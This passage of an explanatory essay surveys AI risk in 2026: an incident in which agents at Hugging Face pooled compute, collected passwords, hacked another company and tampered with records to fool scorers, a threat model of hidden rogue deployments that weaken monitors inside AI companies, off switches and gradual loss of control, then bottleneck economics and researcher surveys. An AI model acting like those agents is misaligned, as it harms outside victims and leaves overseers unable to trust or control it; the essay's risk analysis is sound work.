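LLMs have moved much closer to self-amplification. Baum wrote that he would worry much more if existing LLMs were doing most of the leading research on LLMs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, which is about halfway to a majority. At Hugging Face, the agents also pooled computing power from runs that were meant to be separate, a small-scale form of self-amplification. But no system has yet improved itself without a company's chips, staff and consent.

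The change in strategic ability is even larger. GPT-4 couldn't plan a reversible sentence, while the agents of July 2026 divided up the work, ran projects that outlasted any one agent, and in some cases sacrificed their own runs to get information for the rest. But their strategy was bad. They spent days attacking a company to satisfy a check that didn't exist, and they interfered with one another's work. They lacked judgement about an opponent, which a takeover would need for months or years.

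Manipulation is the hardest ability to measure and seems to have improved the least. The fake accounts that Mythos 5 created were a more elaborate version of GPT-4's lie about its eyesight. Nobody has shown that a model can keep an institution acting against its own interests for long, particularly once somebody there becomes suspicious.

Hacking ability has advanced the most. Baum judged that language models could help a human hacker but not carry out an attack alone, and agents have since done so. They have not yet shown that they can stay inside a system while its owners try to remove them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. METR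 expected that to change substantially within months.

In technology research, models have advanced very far in mathematics and software but much less in physical work. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and found weaknesses in cryptography, but when LLM agents proposed an eye drug, people still ran the laboratory work. To gain power over people, a system would probably need machines as well as mathematical results, and somebody would have to build them.

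Baum doubted that LLM companies had a workable business, but OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, which suggests that economic productivity has risen a lot, at least for work on computers. Agents that support themselves are still hypothetical. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that earn money, buy their own computing and spread across networks. Such agents would also need people to keep the power stations running, or robots that don't yet exist in sufficient numbers.

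The evidence on whether LLMs have dangerous goals is mixed. In 2024, Baum's only evidence was text that LLMs wrote, when prompted, about gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, and they might have been imitating their training text. The agents of 2026 did collect passwords and access, and some did so because these might be useful to the group later, not because their own task required it. They were pursuing test scores, and none of them is known to have had a goal as large as a takeover.

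Baum's method therefore implies that P(T) is higher than in 2024, but the evidence doesn't show whether it has doubled or risen a hundredfold. P(K) could have risen or fallen.

### MIRI's case for catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, worries about systems far more capable than today's language models. *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop at human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones. MIRI therefore expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

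MIRI supports its first step with the example of the board game Go, where programs that had never won a match against a professional became able, within a year, to win every match against the best players. It adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. But success in games is easy to score, and the 2026 results in mathematics likewise support this step only for checkable tasks.

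The steps about goals look stronger after Hugging Face than they did when MIRI wrote. An agent can't finish long, difficult work without persisting through obstacles, and the agents there persisted far past the point where their developers would have wanted them to stop. Their developers had meant to reward skill at hacking exercises, and had partly rewarded cheating. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. (Alignment means getting a model to act reliably as its developers intend, including within the limits they set.)

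The last step of MIRI's argument has the least evidence behind it. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and when nobody can interfere, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to take power. Whether it could depends on whether it is stronger than everyone who would resist and their machines combined, since the police could handle a system with bad goals but ordinary abilities.

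### Amodei's warning about the internet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a smaller disaster that could come sooner. His September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called on the industry to slow down (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

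Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked security specialists about this. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought that swarms of AI agents could already do many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought that taking over everything was nearly impossible, because the internet is a patchwork of different networks and technologies. These views don't really conflict, since a swarm could do enormous damage through a few suppliers without controlling most of the internet.

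Amodei's figure is also less than 1 per cent of a year's world output. Losses of that size would be severe, but they would not be a catastrophe in the sense of mass death or a permanent loss of control, as a nuclear war would be. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) cites researchers at the RAND Corporation, who concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They warned that this could change if armed forces give AI a part in the decision.

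### Cheating is not a wish for power

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent at Hugging Face had not gone rogue but had cheated to do what it was asked. OpenAI had given it hacking exercises and loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking. Greenblatt reports that even agents that tampered with records of their own work were trying to fool the scorer and rarely meant to deceive people. An agent whose aim ends with the test has no reason to seize anything afterwards.

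This is a good reason to doubt that the agents were close to attempting a takeover, but it is less reassuring about what comes next. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, agrees that the agents hadn't developed malicious goals, but he points out that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish a task. An agent that disables a hospital's computers does the same harm to patients whether it is malicious or only pursuing a high score.

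An aim can also outlast the agent that holds it. At Hugging Face, agents left notes and unfinished projects, and other agents took them up. Some stopped thinking about their own exercises and worked for what they called the swarm. The message board preserved the project, so no agent needed an ambition that outlasted its run. Another group might have a more dangerous project, and nothing in the incident shows that agents would abandon it.

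### Machines have off switches

Agents run on chips, and whoever owns the chips can turn them off. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the main model's weights. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that this gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its controller little because it runs on other people's devices, while an AI swarm needs large amounts of computing power. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company can cut it off, and even if it uses a model whose weights are public, somebody has to pay for the chips.

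But people have to know when to use the switch. OpenAI's timeline dates the first message between agents to 12 May. One of its teams saw some of the activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board and brought the same system back into use. Although the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, the alert that finally stopped them didn't come until 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

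Agents could also get computing power without stealing it, by operating secretly inside an AI company. Cotra thinks they will probably be able to sustain a hidden rogue deployment of this kind by about the end of February 2027. The company would keep buying chips and training better models, and the hidden agents could recruit those models and weaken the systems meant to detect rogue agents. Nobody would shut the agents down, because everything would appear to be going well. As staff handed over more of their work, the agents could come to control the company's research, at a time when governments and armies might already depend on its products.

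Cotra feels that the Hugging Face incident is more than halfway from the cheating of early 2026 to a full takeover. That distance can't be measured, so the figure is better read as a sign of how alarmed she is. The route to takeover she describes would also require every later step to succeed while thousands of employees, outside auditors and rival companies fail to notice. But it does show why the cost of computing is a weaker obstacle inside an AI company than outside one.

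### Defenders have AI too

Franzen (2026) argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it didn't, people could fight back with comparably powerful AIs. The first claim is wishful, because intelligence helps a system achieve its goals, but a more intelligent system can have goals that are just as bad. For example, some agents at Hugging Face worked out that they were probably doing something they shouldn't, but continued.

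His second argument is much better, and companies already act on it. After a first automatic scan, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for signs of misconduct. At five minutes each, one person would need nearly 400 working years to review them. Defenders also have more computing power than a rogue group is likely to get, and they can use it openly.

Defenders need AIs that don't fail in the same way as the ones they are guarding against. The agent that carried out Anthropic's earlier search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. At Hugging Face, about 95 per cent of the activity came from one model. More than half of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, so their number gave no protection. Agents also took on goals from other agents' messages, which is a weakness in a guard that has to read those messages. Defenders would do better to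 use models from different developers, together with barriers that don't depend on any model behaving well.

### Giving control away

Off switches and friendly AIs offer less protection if control is lost gradually, as Baum describes, because people still hold the switch but have less and less reason to use it. A manager who can check 1,000 decisions a day sees half of them when agents make 2,000, but only one in a thousand when agents make a million, even though nobody decided to reduce oversight. Other LLMs could check the rest, but people would then be relying on AI to judge whether the agents can be trusted.

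Each decision to hand control to LLMs can be reasonable. In Baum's scenario, LLMs first bring profits and growth, then come to manage the computers that control industry, armed forces and infrastructure. Their behaviour becomes erratic only later, when removing them would itself cause great suffering. No test of a single model would detect this danger, since every model might be working as its owner wished when it was installed.

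People can depend on a system and still control it. Shutting down an electricity grid for a month would cause many deaths, but engineers understand the grid and can replace any part of it. People start to lose control when they can no longer understand or replace the system, perhaps because the staff who knew how to do the work have retired and nobody has trained new ones. AI companies have probably gone furthest in this direction, since LLMs now write and test much of the software the companies use to build the next LLMs.

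Mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them understood if Lean, a program that checks proofs, had verified it. But if nobody understood how a tax system or an army worked anymore, no program could check whether it still served the people it was meant to serve.

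## What limits how much intelligence can change the world?

Practically unbounded potential can still have a limit, as long as that limit is far above changes on the scale of industrialisation. Physical limits are mostly very high. Laws, habits and distrust impose much lower limits, but people can change them, so they affect how fast LLMs change the world more than how much they eventually could.

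### Limits from physics and mathematics

People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 9,000 times as much. Energy use growing at 2 per cent a year would take about 460 years to reach that level, but at 30 per cent a year only 35. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year, with energy use rising in proportion, would therefore have to slow within a lifetime, though only after growing several thousandfold. Computing is limited too, because erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips use thousands of times more, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

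The speed of experiments limits progress much sooner. A mouse lives for two or three years, so testing whether a drug lengthens its life takes about that long, however quickly a model designed the drug. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead of waiting for the outcome, but a drug can improve the sign without improving the outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, and a trial then found that the drugs made patients more likely to die.

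Some things are hard to predict however intelligent the forecaster is. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors keep doubling. If they double every day and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts ten days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would extend it to 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise only to 30. In other cases the data are missing. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the example of particle physicists, who have many theories but too little data to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

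Mathematics also sets limits. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish, so no AI will ever build a perfect bug-finder. Such theorems are usually less restrictive than they sound. Models already find thousands of bugs, because they only have to handle the programs that people write.

### Limits that people set

A technology that works well can still take decades to get approval or find customers. Amodei lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts among the inventions that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Some delays are worthwhile, such as those from clinical trials, which regulators require because experts have often been confident about drugs that turned out to be useless or harmful.

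People who would lose money or status also oppose change, and they may be right that it would hurt them even if society would gain. Lawyers have reasons to resist cheap legal advice from an LLM, and so do clients who have received bad advice from one. But governments can relax rules quickly when they want to, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines, and a rival country or company can go ahead without anyone else's agreement.

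### The bottleneck formula

A bottleneck is a step that AI doesn't speed up and that therefore limits the whole process. If AI makes a share s of a process instant and leaves the rest alone, the process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years: three for discovery, one for safety tests in animals, five for human trials and one for the regulator's review. Discovery's share of the time, s, is 0.3. If discovery becomes instant, the programme takes seven years, which is about 1.4 times as fast. If discovery becomes only ten times as fast, the programme takes 7.3 years. Making discovery instant rather than ten times as fast therefore saves less than four months.

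The bound rises very steeply as s approaches 1:

| Share made instant | Speed-up | What remains of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 7 years |
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 1 year |
| 99% | 100 times | 5 weeks |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 4 days |

Halving the time a process takes always doubles its speed, however short that time already is. Cutting nine years from a ten-year programme makes it ten times as fast, and cutting another 11 months makes it 12 times as fast again. AI could therefore improve for years with little visible effect on a process, then transform it by removing the last few delays.

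The formula describes how long one project takes, assuming people keep all the old steps. It doesn't cover how many projects can run at the same time. A laboratory that can't shorten an experiment may still be able to run a hundred at once, if it has the money and equipment.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's forecast for biology depends on running many projects in parallel. Economists use "marginal returns" to describe how much one more unit of labour or land adds. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He lists five factors that limit the benefit: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans and the laws of physics. Intelligence can get around some of them over time, for example by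 finding an experiment on cells that replaces a slower one on animals.

He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He guesses that it would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. His list of possible results includes cutting cancer by 95 per cent or more and extending the human lifespan to 150 years.

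That is a tenfold speed-up. Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR. He doesn't think every experiment could go ten times as fast, but he thinks laboratories with enough talent could make ten times as many of these discoveries, because most of them don't depend on one another. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, since some experiments have to follow others.

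His best evidence is that biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. More intelligence might have shortened that wait. He also points out that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill. However, we would see the same pattern if one success brought a researcher better equipment and more money. Looking back at ideas that worked also leaves out the equally promising ones that failed, which a model would propose too and somebody would have to test.

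Amodei has a good answer to the objection about clinical trials, which is that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A common rule for the number of patients needed in each group of a trial is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the natural variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while one with d = 0.8 needs only 25. But a trial also has to look for harm. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, doctors must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. Better drugs would therefore shorten trials most where patients are dying and will accept unknown risks.

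Amodei's forecast about biology starts from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. Today's models meet his condition of proving unsolved theorems. They don't clearly meet his condition of working alone for weeks like a capable employee, since in October OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. So it is too early to tell whether he was right about biology.

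### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades rather than years. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing AI methods, making products from them, deciding to use a product, and spreading it through the economy. A hospital might buy a diagnostic tool in a month and then take years to settle who acts on its warnings and who is liable when it is wrong.

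"AI as Normal Technology" describes a world in which people stay in control and more and more of their work consists of controlling AI. It calls superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent, and argues that drastic policies based on it would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal technology. The paper presents this world as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. Even if that forecast is right, it can be a poor guide to rare disasters.

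Later that year, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) summarised the argument by saying that there is a long causal chain between AI capability and impact. It added that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, because OpenAI was only testing the models. The chain describes AI in hospitals and law firms better than it describes an agent that reaches the internet during a test.

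Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they keep the central claim that human and organisational change will set the pace more than capability will. But they now take recursive self-improvement, which the guide had called hypothetical, seriously enough to make measuring it their first line of research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents.

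They have also changed their emphasis. The 2025 essay mainly used bottlenecks to explain why change would be slow. The 2026 essay criticises people who stop at that explanation, and calls for dramatic institutional change. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they argue, the next question is how to speed up testing, for example with computer simulations. This makes their view more useful but harder to test, because slow change could mean either that the bottlenecks were strong or that nobody carried out the reforms.

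Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of technological determinism, which they say often ignores bottlenecks. This criticism is unfair, because Amodei's essay lists five. The two sides mainly disagree about how fast people and AI can get around the bottlenecks, and neither has much direct evidence. Both would probably support the same reforms to drug testing.

### Why growth estimates differ so much

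Economists have tried to quantify the bottlenecks. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average saving on each. In Fortune (2024), he put the share at 4.6 per cent over a decade and the saving at about 14 per cent, which gives a ten-year gain of roughly 0.66 per cent in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labour and capital. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu's estimate is now about 0.55 per cent.

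Multiplying the share of tasks by the savings is sound for small changes, so the result depends on those two inputs. With 30 per cent of tasks and savings of 40 per cent, the same method gives 12 per cent. Acemoglu chose his share of tasks in 2024, when he regarded LLMs as gimmicks that could write Shakespearean sonnets, and models have improved a great deal since. A low figure is still defensible as a forecast that companies will be slow to adopt LLMs, and better models alone would not refute that forecast.

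Other economists ask what happens when AI does some tasks almost for free and people still have to do the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that remain "weak links". If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, total output grows by a factor of

[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is low in a hospital, for example, if even perfect diagnoses can't make up for having no nurses. When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the equation becomes the bottleneck formula.

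Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2 per cent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Work that people can do at a computer accounts for perhaps a third. Automating all of it would raise output by 19 per cent if σ is 0.3, by 50 per cent if it is 0.5, and by 238 per cent if it is 0.75. Economists disagree about σ, and their evidence comes from times when no large group of tasks was becoming nearly free.

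Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving as they have across American business, and growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030, and incomes become infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks remain, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which is 0.5 per cent a year in the model. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti got their figures for past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, which they call heroic.

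*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Institute, is not fully independent of the earlier study because Charles Jones worked on both. It sets σ at 0.5, covers only the years to 2030, leaves out rapid progress in robots, and assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios.

| Scenario or estimate | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
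| Acemoglu | AI affects 4.6% of tasks and saves about 14% on each | Productivity up 0.66% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Effects close to Acemoglu's | GDP up 1.6% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Close to what American adults expect | GDP up 8.3% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 | GDP up 32% by 2030 |
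| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Machines improve at their past average rate | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | Machines improve as computers have, and no task always needs people | Infinite income by about 2060 |

Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds less than 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. That feedback makes growth explosive in other models, including models of AI improving itself. The review of this work in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads through tasks fast enough.

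Several recent papers differ on which kind of work will resist automation longest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points to physical work, and finds that people keep jobs even with unlimited computing if there is one essential physical task that machines can't do at any cost. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points to work that is new each time, and predicts gains comparable to those from electricity or computing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points to human checking, and argues that even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the last 1 per cent of essential oversight would prevent explosive growth.

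But a bottleneck that rules out infinite growth can still allow a great deal of it. If AI became infinitely productive at 99 per cent of the economy, the formula above would give about seven times today's output when σ is 0.3, and 100 times when it is 0.5. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would take about a century to reach the first level and about 230 years to reach the second. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Even if the two sides agreed on the weak links, they could still disagree about how long the last ones will remain.

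### What the figures show so far

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of an economics journal, discusses Jones's point that electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not raise that rate. A desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. This history is a strong reason to expect AI's economic effects to be delayed, but a weaker reason to expect that no technology could ever raise the growth rate, since none of the earlier ones could do most of what an office worker does.

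Productivity figures don't yet show a break with the past. Output per hour in American businesses rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4 per cent. Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent since 1947. The improvement on the previous cycle began three years before ChatGPT was released.

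Economists read such numbers differently. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, while Erik Brynjolfsson thought a take-off was finally visible. Brynjolfsson pointed out that the government had cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, although the economy had kept growing. Imas also saw signs of AI in the revised data in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review updated in March 2026. But firms can hire fewer people for many reasons other than AI.

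Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The models predict a fall if AI replaces labour, but this fall could have other causes. Korinek and colleagues find that nearly all the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027, so we can't tell from today's figures which scenario we are in.

GDP would also leave out some of the largest effects. If AI gave everyone ten more years of healthy life, economic statistics would include only part of the benefit. They also wouldn't reflect the risk of a pandemic that someone was still planning.

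### Whether harm meets the same limits

Weak links slow down the benefits of AI because every essential part of a process has to work. But someone who wants to stop the process may need to break only one part. Jones (2026) therefore concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may also speed up the risks.

Suppose a service depends on 20 parts, each of which works 99 per cent of the time. All 20 work at once about 82 per cent of the time, so an engineer who wants a reliable service has to improve nearly every part. An attacker who tries all 20 parts, with a 5 per cent chance of breaking each, has a 64 per cent chance of breaking at least one.

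Attackers also skip steps that slow down a drug company, which has to test a medicine, win approval for it and persuade doctors to use it. Suppose an attack takes ten weeks, nine of which are spent finding flaws and writing code. If a model does that work instantly, the attack becomes ten times as fast, while instant discovery made the drug programme only 1.4 times as fast. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

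In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) go further and argue that destructive uses of any new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, so each invention brings a period of harm before institutions adapt. Two of their examples, social media and junk food, fit this argument badly because they spread through millions of people choosing to use or buy them, which didn't require anyone to destroy anything.

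People who want to cause harm face practical obstacles too. Somebody who wants to release a disease still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and only about 5 per cent of the novices with LLMs finished the core tasks in the large laboratory trial. An attack that needs ten steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, has less than a 3 per cent chance overall. Attackers also have to work in secret, so they can't hire openly, ask a supplier for help or rehearse in public. These obstacles are a good reason to think that most attempts will fail, but they are less reassuring for a contagious disease, because a single successful release could be enough to cause drastic harm.

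Some serious harms need as much cooperation as any benefit. Mass unemployment requires employers to adopt AI, and a gradual loss of control requires governments and companies to hand over decisions. The habits and rules that delay cures would delay these harms too. But some benefits need hardly any cooperation, as when a developer fixes a software flaw and sends the update to every user. So the effects that need the fewest people to agree, good or bad, can come fastest.

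### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan propose countering the attacker's advantage with resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The main alternative is nonproliferation, keeping dangerous models away from people who would misuse them, which they consider brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons controls could restrict enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable material, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Strict control would therefore require governments to decide which models and research people may share.

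Resilience can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. In the example of the 20 parts, suppose each part has a backup that the attacker must break separately, also with a 5 per cent chance. The chance of stopping the service falls from 64 per cent to about 5 per cent. But if a part and its backup run on the same software, one flaw may disable both. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Using the same AI model in a part and its backup would be one way to lose the backup's protection.

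When computer worms did billions of dollars of damage in the early years of the internet, engineers responded with faster repairs, safer browsers and payments to people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Programs have long been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and defenders have used them too. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

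A weakness of this plan is that hospitals, schools and power companies must carry out most of it, and Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory implies that these organisations will change slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs many bodies to act together and that the American government is bad at this. They also accept that restricting access to the strongest models may help in the short run. Even a few months' delay could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to install fixes, though many of them lack the staff.

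## What do researchers expect, and how much weight can their estimates bear?

AI has never caused human extinction or ended most diseases, so nobody can measure how often it leads to either. People who want a number usually ask AI researchers. The best-known figure is 5 per cent, the median probability that researchers in a 2023 survey gave to an outcome as bad as extinction.

### The 2023 survey

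AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) reports the results. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence". They then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

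Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of extremely good outcomes, such as rapid growth in human flourishing.

Sixty-four per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Most of them therefore think the same technology could go either way, and the field is not split between people who expect a golden age and people who expect a disaster. This supports the weakest reading of the claim, that drastic effects are possible, much more than the reading that they are likely. The median answers were 10 per cent for extremely good outcomes and 5 per cent for extremely bad ones, and someone who gave exactly those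 answers would leave 85 per cent for milder outcomes.

Respondents' fears also didn't rise with their expectations of progress. Between the 2022 survey and this one, the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, while the average probability they gave an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

### What worries researchers most

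A team at University College London (UCL) objected that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 it instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, compared with 10.6 per cent for malicious use, 9.9 per cent for misuse, 8.8 per cent for misinformation and 7.1 per cent for jobs. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, and 1 per cent a loss of human agency, so at most 8.4 per cent named existential risk or either of these.

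O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but the answers don't establish this because the question let each person name only one worry. A driver might name repair bills as their main worry about owning a car and still think a fatal crash likely enough to wear a seat belt. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed.

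The AI Impacts respondents ranked their worries in much the same order. False information ranked first among 11 scenarios, and 86 per cent said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Researchers can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 5 per cent chance, so the two surveys conflict much less than the headlines about them do.

The UCL survey shows that worry depends on what people expect of the technology. About 5 per cent of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, against 1 per cent of those who didn't. Hype was named by 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how capable AI will become, and there is now far more evidence on that question. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out that the survey took place before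 reasoning models arrived. At that time, 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9 per cent saw more risks.

### Opinion since 2025

Twenty-five leading researchers at AI companies and universities gave interviews in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Twenty of them identified such automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The topic of the interviews probably raised that number, since people who have just spent an hour discussing one danger are likely to rank it highly. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive progress than those at the companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, and the leading companies now have stronger models than the ones they release.

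In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Someone could sign this without wanting to slow down yet, and because it is a petition, the signatures include only people who agreed.

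The bluntest warnings came in September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that the researcher accused the industry of not having internalised the "civilizational stakes" of its race towards superintelligence. Several others then gave their own views:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called the risk from present models low but, according to Common Dreams, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent.
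- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.
- Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

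These are individual opinions, and they vary widely even among people who are worried. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives an estimate of about 50 per cent. The estimates are also not independent, since safety researchers read the same papers and several were responding to the same resignation.

Support for slowing down seems to have spread beyond this group. In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27 per cent chose the current speed and 39 per cent chose faster progress. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These figures would show a shift in opinion only if similar people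 had answered the same question in both surveys. The 2023 respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Someone could favour slowing every project and still oppose slowing one company while its rivals carried on.

### How wording changes the numbers

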